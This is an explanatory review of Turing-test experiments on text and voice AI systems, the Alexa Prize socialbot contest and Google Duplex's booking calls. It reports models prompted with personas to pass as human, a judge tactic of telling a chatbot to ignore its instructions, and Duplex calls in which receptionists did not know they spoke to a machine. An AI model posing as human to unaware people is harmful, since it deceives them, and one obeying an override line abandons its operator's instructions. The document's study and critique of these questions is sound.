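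In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also supplied facts a participant would know, such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character, which they chose after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones says that a convincing model had to write in fragments, as people do when they text. Typing errors were harder to get right, because a model told to misspell words would misspell every word.

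The researchers also included ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognize an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges picked each machine instead of the real person.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
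| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing unless judges picked it as the human significantly less than half the time. This rule is easier to satisfy in a small experiment, which can miss a real difference. Undergraduates picked LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, as the human in 45% of 108 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so students might be able to identify the machine up to 64% of the time. The result for GPT-4.5 is stronger, because both groups of judges picked it significantly more often than the real person.

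But a 73% win rate also means the machine was distinguishable from the people, because a judge who reversed every verdict would have found the human in 73% of games. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score is a sign of a faulty experiment.

Jones and Bergen instead think that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than most of the human participants did. They add that people might have matched its score if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the score partly measures judges' beliefs about people and machines, which can change.

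### What the judges asked about

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or personal experiences in half of the games. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

The most successful judges said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried to override the chatbot's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either. Questions about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind because their training data is full of such descriptions. They also caution that the strange messages may not have caused the success, since the judges who thought of them may have been better at the game.

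Undergraduates were better than Prolific workers at finding the human. They also asked more logic and math questions, but this doesn't explain their advantage, because they were more accurate with almost every other kind of question too. They may have benefited from talking to fellow students, whom they could ask about campus lunch spots or current slang.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a commenter describes catching a machine on the researchers' public website by asking how many words were in a nine-word sentence. The machine answered eight, and gave the same answer after claiming to have recounted. The person answered nine and seemed puzzled to be asked again. The commenter didn't know which model it was, so the story doesn't show how often such a question would expose GPT-4.5.

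Judges also gave a reason for each verdict. The most common were the style of the writing (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some judges cited only a gut feeling.

### Mistakes that look human

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is better understood as a test of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence. Computers now do arithmetic and play chess so well that those skills no longer suggest a person. In a statement from UC San Diego, Bergen said the models had won by making mistakes like a human would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

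The paper supports this only in part, because the researchers didn't count each machine's mistakes. They classified the judges' reasons and found that verdicts were especially accurate when a judge decided a witness was human because it lacked knowledge. One judge wrote that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". This suggests that the machines imitated ignorance less well than they imitated style.

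ELIZA's results show how much a verdict can depend on judges' expectations. Judges picked ELIZA as the human about as often as they picked GPT-4o with the basic prompt. Some did so because ELIZA was sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI system to be polite.

Some people question whether the models really passed, because the persona prompt mattered so much. Jones and Bergen answer that every computer program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behavior into a model so that it needed no prompt. They add that a model with no instructions would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. But the models did much worse with the basic prompt, even though it also told them to appear human. Bergen's explanation is that they could behave like people but were not as good at working out what behavior would seem human.

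### Longer chats and stricter rules

In January 2025, two months before Jones and Bergen first released their results, Temtsin and colleagues reported a test that the machine failed. They used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and set no time limit. Games lasted 14 minutes on average, and 97% of judges identified the machine. The researchers also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, in which judges did about as well as they would have by guessing. By that comparison, the machine fell far short of Turing's standard.

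Temtsin and colleagues argue that five minutes is too short. Rahimov and colleagues make the same objection to Jones and Bergen's test and add several others:

- The conversations contained few messages.
- Nobody received a bonus for a correct verdict.
- The same people switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them.
- Judges failed to recognize ELIZA in almost a quarter of games, so some may not have been paying attention.

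Jones and Bergen tested the objection about time in their third experiment, where every game lasted the full 15 minutes and a typical conversation contained 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, so both passed. They picked ELIZA in 17%.

These games were about as long as those of Temtsin and colleagues, so length alone can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo failed. The two teams also used different models, prompts and judges, and nobody has tested these differences separately. More time may still help judges a little, since LLaMa-3.1 won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers and 56% of the longer ones, but a gap of that size could be chance.

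Rahimov and colleagues ran their own test to try to remove the other faults. The judge and the human witness each earned 50 cents for taking part and another 50 if the judge was right. Each learned only one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. The judge then chatted with the human witness and the machine for five minutes.

In a simpler version, participants talked for two minutes to a single partner, which was always a machine. The researchers report that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple test but failed the stricter one. The two tests differed in length, payment, the quiz and the number of partners, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered. The number of partners is unlikely to explain the result by itself, since Jones and Bergen's judges also saw a person and a machine side by side and still chose wrongly.

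Expert judges might also do better. Jones and Bergen found no reliable link between judges' accuracy and their knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots, but the judges were ordinary people. Jones and Bergen suggest testing specialists in AI or psychology, paying for correct verdicts, and letting judges practice with feedback. Judges in their experiments never learned whether their verdicts were right, so they had little chance to improve over four rounds.

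*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a text test in Finnish in May 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the experiment was small. Judges had to ask at least three questions and say after each pair of answers which respondent they thought was human. Of 66 people who registered, 36 finished. If each of the 36 gave one final verdict, a machine could pass even if most of them recognized it, because a standard one-sided test would require 24 correct verdicts (67%) to show that judges were doing better than guessing.

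On the EA Forum, the commenter who had asked the word-counting question argued at first that nobody should say the test had been passed until a machine passed a much stricter version. Another commenter cited Turing's forecast, which assumed an average judge and five minutes of questions, and the first agreed that the models had met those terms. The models do seem to have met the forecast's terms, but whether a machine could also fool a trained and well-paid judge for several hours remains open.

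### Nine systems in recorded conversations

Judges in a typed Turing test cannot hear the participants' voices. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in what they describe as the first Turing test of such systems.

Twenty-eight volunteers talked to the systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese, for about 20 to 60 seconds per conversation. A volunteer might ask to borrow an umbrella, or tell a system playing their mother about a bad math grade. The researchers used the same opening lines for every system. Some conversations began with a prompt that assigned the system a role, sometimes with an added instruction to sound more human. In others, the volunteer just began with an opinion.

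The researchers then put the recordings in an online game. Listeners earned points for correctly judging whether the second speaker in a conversation was a person or a machine. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments. They also heard conversations between two people and scripted ones in which speech software read both parts.

| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
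|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |

No system came near the rate at which listeners judged real people to be human, or the 50% pass mark that Li and colleagues had set. Listeners judged one speaker at a time and could call everyone human, so 50% is a less natural pass mark here than in a three-party test, and the rate for real people is a better standard.

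The 87% for English is probably based on very few judgments. Listeners correctly identified the real people about 70% of the time across both languages combined, so if the rates were 87% in English and 70% in Chinese, nearly all of those judgments must have been of Chinese conversations. The Chinese rate is therefore more reliable, and it is still more than three times the highest Chinese rate for any of the nine systems.

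The set-up gave the machines several advantages. Li and colleagues removed recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, answered in the wrong language or became aggressive. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, because most systems couldn't imitate them. They evened out the pauses and volume, and listeners could not ask questions. A machine that fails under these conditions would probably do worse in a live conversation with a suspicious judge.

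The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't describe the best voice systems of late 2026. The researchers kept the conversations short partly because some systems couldn't produce longer ones. Listeners who said they knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen found no such difference in text, perhaps because experience with AI voices helps people recognize an AI's voice more than its writing.

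### What gave the voices away

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the conversations on 18 features, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). The systems scored close to people on remembering what was said and on logical coherence, and they generally pronounced words correctly.

The systems did much worse on delivery. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none at all, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly took a breath. Their emotional tone was weak in the words and weaker in the voice. They also agreed, thanked and apologized too much and spoke in formal, written-style sentences. In the paper's example, a system told about a five-day trip to Korea calls it "absolutely amazing".

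Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of the scores, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. This knowledge could have biased them toward rating machines as more mechanical. The overall pattern is still plausible, because the listeners in the game didn't know which speakers were machines but recognized them most of the time.

The scripted recordings help separate the effect of the voice from that of the conversation. Some scripts were lightly edited real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The speech software read them in copies of the volunteers' voices. Listeners judged the second speaker human about 36% of the time, compared with 70% for real people and 16% for the nine systems. A synthetic voice was therefore enough to expose many speakers even when the words were suitable. The drop from 36% to 16% suggests that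 the systems' replies and manner also made them seem less human, although their voices differed from those in the scripted recordings.

Part of the gap between text and speech may come from the prompts rather than the voice. Jones and Bergen had searched for a persona that worked, while Li and colleagues gave every system the same brief roles. Without a persona, even GPT-4.5 failed in text. GPT-4o scored similarly in both studies, with 21% in text using the basic prompt, 26% in spoken English and 23% in spoken Chinese.

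The same model did far better in text when it was given a persona. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, in which judges chatted with one partner at a time. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67%. With GPT-4o playing a persona, the rate was 77%. Measuring the effect of the voice would require testing one model with the same persona in both text and speech, which no one appears to have done.

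Even with a good persona, a spoken system must also get the pitch, length and stress of each word right, for listeners who have heard people talk all their lives. In text, a short casual message can hide many flaws, and a typing error may look natural.

The systems could be rated coherent even if they misheard some details, because a chat about a holiday seldom depends on one exact name or number. The voice agents that Ray and colleagues tested often failed on such details.

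### Newer tests of voices

More recent studies have tested only parts of a spoken conversation. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff with the same words spoken by six commercial speech synthesizers. Listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then both versions of the reply, over a simulated phone line.

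Listeners chose the synthesizer 19% of the time when asked which speaker sounded more like a real person. A different group chose it 36% of the time when asked which speaker they would rather talk to. One product, from Cartesia, matched the actors on the second question, at 49%, but not on the first. People may therefore be happy to talk to an assistant they can easily recognize as a machine, which is useful for companies that sell assistants and don't need them to pass as human.

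The products also ranked differently on the two questions. Google's synthesizer was below average at sounding human but about average as a speaker people wanted to talk to. Listeners preferred to talk to speakers whose pitch varied more, but this variation did not make a voice seem more human. The study tested only the voice, because people supplied the words. The synthesizers received no information about the conversation.

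According to Briefly's *Humans flunk the Turing test for voices as bots get chattier*, a team led by the psychologist Nadine Lavan played people recordings of real speakers and AI copies of the same voices. The listeners did little better than chance at telling them apart. Li and colleagues also used copied voices in their scripted conversations, but listeners identified those as AI about 64% of the time. Copying how someone sounds may be easier than using that voice convincingly in a conversation, though the two teams also used different software and recordings.

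Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses a study in which Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested how four newer voice systems, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, respond to a speaker's tone. The study's title, "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", indicates that the systems still had trouble with meaning carried by the voice. That could give a system away in a live conversation, for example if it answered a sarcastic remark as though it were sincere. No later study appears to have repeated a full spoken Turing test with systems from 2026.

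### Accuracy in the same conversations

Neither Jones and Bergen nor Li and colleagues scored the machines' answers for correctness or repeated questions to see whether the answers changed, so their results do not measure error rates or consistency.

The text test could still provide some evidence on accuracy, because Jones and Bergen have published every conversation. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in about 120 of the 1,023 five-minute games, and someone could check those replies. But each model would have only a few such replies, and the persona might have changed the answers.

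The speech recordings provide less evidence. In the main test, listeners heard nine conversations per system in each language, and all nine had different openings. The rating for logical coherence measures whether a reply follows sensibly from the one before, so a false statement can still rate highly.

Li and colleagues compared the pass rates of four of the systems with their scores on a separate test of reasoning about sound. The correlation was 0.05, and they concluded that reasoning ability and humanlikeness are nearly unrelated. Four systems are far too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, so systems that reason better could be much more convincing as humans, or much less.

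## Public trials of conversation: the Alexa Prize and Google Duplex

Amazon and Google have tested conversational programs on members of the public who, unlike the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments, had not signed up to tell people from machines. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams, let Alexa users chat with experimental programs and rate them. Google Duplex called restaurants and hair salons to make bookings, and in a recording that Google played in 2018, the receptionist didn't know that the caller was a machine.

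### How the Alexa Prize worked

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest, in September 2016. Each team built a socialbot, Amazon's name for a program that chats about subjects such as sports, politics and entertainment. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports that when a user asked Alexa to chat, Amazon connected them to a random socialbot without saying which team had built it. Afterwards, Alexa asked the user to answer the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars.

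The goal of the Alexa Prize was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation rated at least 4 out of 5. By the fifth contest, Amazon required a score of at least 4.0 from a panel of judges, and the judges had to find that at least two-thirds of the conversations in the final stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The first team to do this would win a $1 million research grant for its university.

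In the 2018 Alexa Prize final, one person talked to a socialbot while three judges independently assessed the conversation (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*). The conversation ended when two of the three judges signaled that it should, and the judges then gave it one to five stars.

### Five contests without a winner of the grant

The table lists the winners of the first four contests. The 2020 score comes from Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020), the winning group's own page. The 2020 duration is for all the finalists. It is inferred from a VentureBeat report that conversations in the 2021 final averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds, more than double the average in the previous final.

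| Final | Winner | Average score out of 5 | Average conversation | Source for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s | Amazon |
| 2018 | University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s | Amazon |
| 2020 | Emory University | 3.81 | under 6 min 21 s (all finalists) | Emory NLP |
| 2021 | Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s | Amazon |

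The University of California, Santa Barbara, won the fifth contest in 2023. No team met the goal in any of the five contests, though Emory came within 0.2 points of the required score. The best year for conversation length was 2021, when all three finalists had at least some conversations that lasted 20 minutes. VentureBeat reported that only one socialbot conversation or team had managed that in the first three contests.

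The scores don't reliably show progress from year to year, because the judges and their expectations could change. Amazon checked this in 2018 by sending a few users to the 2017 winner, with its information updated. Users rated all the 2018 finalists higher than the old winner, even though the winning score in the final had fallen from 3.17 to 3.1.

Public ratings did not rise steadily either. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports that the best seven-day average for any socialbot in the third contest was 3.71. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports that the best in the fifth was 3.50. By then the teams were using large language models. Their socialbots may have been no better, or people may have come to expect more.

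Public conversations were also much shorter than those in the finals. Khatri and colleagues report a median of 2 minutes 18 seconds for public conversations in 2018, when the winner averaged almost ten minutes in front of the judges. People at home could leave whenever they liked, and *Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, mentions that users often entered the contest by accident and left after one or two turns.

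### What a star rating rewards

Users rated the socialbot on whether they would like to talk to it again. A wrong answer lowers such a rating only if the user notices it and minds. Venkatesh and colleagues observed that some users expected accurate answers, while others wanted a friendly listener. Similar conversations could therefore earn five stars from a lonely user and one star from a user with a question about baseball.

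Users disagreed widely in the first contest. Their ratings averaged about 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5, slightly more spread out than if they had given each number of stars equally often. The average also includes only users who chose to leave a rating. *Athena 2.0* reports that about 20% of users did so. If those users gave an average of 3.4 and the other 80% would have given an average of 2.5, the average for everyone would have been about 2.7.

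The mix of new and returning users also affects average ratings. Khatri and colleagues describe a small study in which a socialbot called Iris suggested topics to suit each user. Returning users rated it 4.02 with the suggestions and 2.80 without them, while new users rated it 3.22 with them and 3.65 without. Returning users seem to have liked the suggestions, but because most users were new, the overall average was slightly lower with them (3.33) than without them (3.46), a difference that could be due to chance.

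Teams also found ways to raise their ratings without improving their socialbots' conversation. In 2017 some added games and quizzes, which brought higher ratings and longer sessions. Amazon told the teams to remove these features and banned them the next year. Another team, Alana, removed parts of its socialbot one at a time to see how the ratings changed. A set of rules based on ELIZA, a program that had no factual knowledge, affected the ratings most.

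A small change in the question lowered the ratings. Amazon recruited more than 2,000 users to rate conversations specifically on how engaging they were, and these users gave an average of 2.4, compared with 3 from users in general.

Amazon measured errors separately, but mostly not factual errors such as a wrong date or team. Its response error rate counted irrelevant or inappropriate replies, because Khatri and colleagues thought correctness too hard to judge in open conversation. A false reply could therefore go uncounted if it was fluent and relevant. In 2018, the rate fell from around 35% to about 11% by the end of the semifinals. Accuracy also played only a small part in choosing the 2020 finalists. Amazon's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020) reports that three teams qualified on user ratings alone, and lists accuracy among several criteria for the other two places.

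### Prasad's case against the Turing test

Amazon decided from the start that the contest would not be a Turing test. *Meanwhile, in the land of Alexa* (2016) quotes an Amazon representative telling the journalist Steven Levy that the Turing test "comes down to human gullibility". The representative pointed out that Alexa could find one song among millions within a second, which no person can do.

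In *The Turing Test is Obsolete*, published in December 2020, Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, argued that the test ignores what computers do best. To pass, a machine would have to pause before giving the cube root of 3,434,756, although it could answer at once. The test also uses only text, while assistants can hear and sense their surroundings. Someone who asks an assistant to turn off the garage lights wants the lights off and a short "ok" or "done", not a conversation. Prasad added that people want to know when they are talking to an AI, and that machines built to fool them are a real danger. He wanted AI to combine humanlike qualities, such as common sense, with a machine's speed and memory.

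Prasad had a stake in the answer because he led the science behind Alexa, which had never passed a Turing test and was good at the quick lookups and simple commands he wanted to count. But he, Venkatesh and their colleagues had rejected the test in a paper almost three years earlier, so he hadn't invented the objection to excuse a failure. Hayes and Ford, who sold no assistants, had argued much the same in 1995.

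He was right on the main point. A person who asks how far Seattle is from Boston gains nothing from a pause that makes the machine seem human. His complaint about text is weaker, because researchers can run the test in speech, as Li and colleagues later did. His warning about deception is a good reason not to build assistants that pose as people, but it isn't an objection to an experiment whose participants know that one of the speakers may be a machine.

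Prasad's garage lights example shows that the Turing test is the wrong measure for an assistant, but it doesn't show that Alexa does well on the right one. A reply of "Done" is useful only if the lights are off, and someone would have to count how often they are. In a comment about Prasad's essay on the technology site Slashdot, a reader said they had asked Alexa that day to start a stopwatch, and it had displayed an internet search for "stopwatch" instead. This is only one anecdote, but it involves the same kind of request Prasad chose.

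Amazon's own measures also had some of the faults that Prasad and his colleagues found in Turing's test. Venkatesh and colleagues had objected that the test encourages plausible replies with little information in them. Star ratings can do the same, as Alana's borrowing from ELIZA suggests. Another paper Prasad co-wrote describes how Amazon had people grade individual replies on a five-step scale in 2018. The highest grade was for replies that were accurate, complete and hard to identify as a machine's, so an accurate reply that obviously came from a bot could get only the second-highest.

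### Google's calls to a salon and a restaurant

Google had already faced the problem of deception with Duplex. In May 2018 it released recordings of the system calling a hair salon to make an appointment and a restaurant to ask for a table. Fortune (2018) described a caller that sounded "amazingly human", with the occasional "um" and "mmhm".

Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explain how the system produced this effect. A neural network trained on anonymized phone conversations sat between the speech recognizer and the synthesizer. It computed each reply from the recognized text, the audio, the call so far and the details of the booking. The "hmm"s and "uh"s made the voice more natural and filled the time while the software was working. When a person would expect an instant answer, as after "hello?", Duplex switched to faster models that recognized speech with less confidence.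 In extreme cases it didn't wait for the main network at all.

Duplex worked only because its conversations were narrow. Google trained Duplex's language understanding separately for each task, and Leviathan and Matias state that it "cannot carry out general conversations". Even in a booking call, "OK for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people, and the sentence that settles which one may have come much earlier.

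Two days after the announcement, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a larger claim, quoted in Synced's *Alphabet Chairman* (2018): "In the domain of making appointments, it passes the Turing test". He had an obvious interest in the product's success, but he limited the claim to one kind of conversation.

The calls did not meet Turing's conditions even within that limit. The receptionist wasn't trying to detect a machine, had no human caller to compare it with, and gave no verdict. Most people who answer a salon's phone assume the caller is a person, and a request for a haircut gives them no reason to check. Google also chose which recordings to release, so the recordings don't show how often calls went well. Pressman (2018), in *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations*, reported on a demonstration for journalists that June and concluded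 that Duplex could not yet be credited with passing the test.

The recordings are better evidence that Duplex could deceive somebody who wasn't on guard. According to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, critics objected most to the receptionist not knowing she was speaking to an AI. One critic quoted there called it "morally wrong" for the assistant to act like a human and deceive people. Rishi Chandra, a Google vice president, answered that the company wanted to be very transparent about where the calls came from. The NZ Herald reported that Matias had earlier told CNET only that the software would "likely" identify itself.

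Google Duplex works just as well as a booking service when it identifies itself as a machine, since a restaurant can still write down the name and time. But such a call can't count as passing a Turing test, because the person answering no longer has to guess whether the caller is human.

### Who was making the calls

Google released Duplex in stages. Gruber (2018) quotes the plan, which began with questions about holiday hours and ended with haircut appointments. *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019) reports that the service started in four locations in November 2018 and reached 43 states in March 2019. By May, many owners of Android phones and iPhones could use it to book a table.

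The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) then reported that, according to Google, a human started about 25% of Duplex's calls. Google also said that a human stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the software started, or about 11 in every 100 calls overall.

| Out of 100 Duplex calls in 2019 | Calls |
|---|---|
| A person placed the call | 25 |
| The software placed it and a person stepped in | about 11 |
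| The software handled the whole call | about 64 |

The reporters tried the service more than a dozen times and got four bookings, three of them made by people. If humans started 25% of calls at random, they would start at least three out of four only about 5% of the time, but these calls weren't random. Two of the three went to the same Tibetan restaurant, and Google said it might have used a person there because it wasn't sure the restaurant took reservations. Google also used people when it suspected a request was spam, according to the Times. Some of the human calls therefore reflect caution about whom to call rather than the software's inability to handle a conversation.

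Two of the bookings show that the sound of a call reveals little about who made it. At Lao Thai Kitchen, the waiter Jimmy Tran took a call from a man with an Irish accent who worked in a call center, and thought the voice "perfectly human". At Bowl'd Korean Rice Bar, the software made the call and introduced itself as Google's automated booking service. The manager, Jin Park, asked it to repeat the date and the number of guests several times, then asked whether there would be children. It replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Park said it was "like a real person talking".

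Listeners would give both calls full marks for sounding human, but the software completed only the second. Neither call was a blind test, because the reporters had told the restaurants about the experiment beforehand.

Google's percentages don't measure accuracy either. They show that the software attempted 75% of the calls and finished at most 85% of those without help. A call with no human help could still end without a table, or with one for the wrong evening, and the voice would sound just as natural if the software had misunderstood "OK for 4". To find the software's success rate, Google would have had to compare each finished booking with the user's request. It would also have had to count separately any restaurant that refuses small parties, as several did when the reporters called, since no caller could have booked that table.

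Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, told the Times that the company wasn't pushing hard to remove people from the process, because doing so could make the calls worse for restaurants. The human callers probably made Duplex more reliable, but they also made it impossible to judge from its bookings how reliable the software was by itself.
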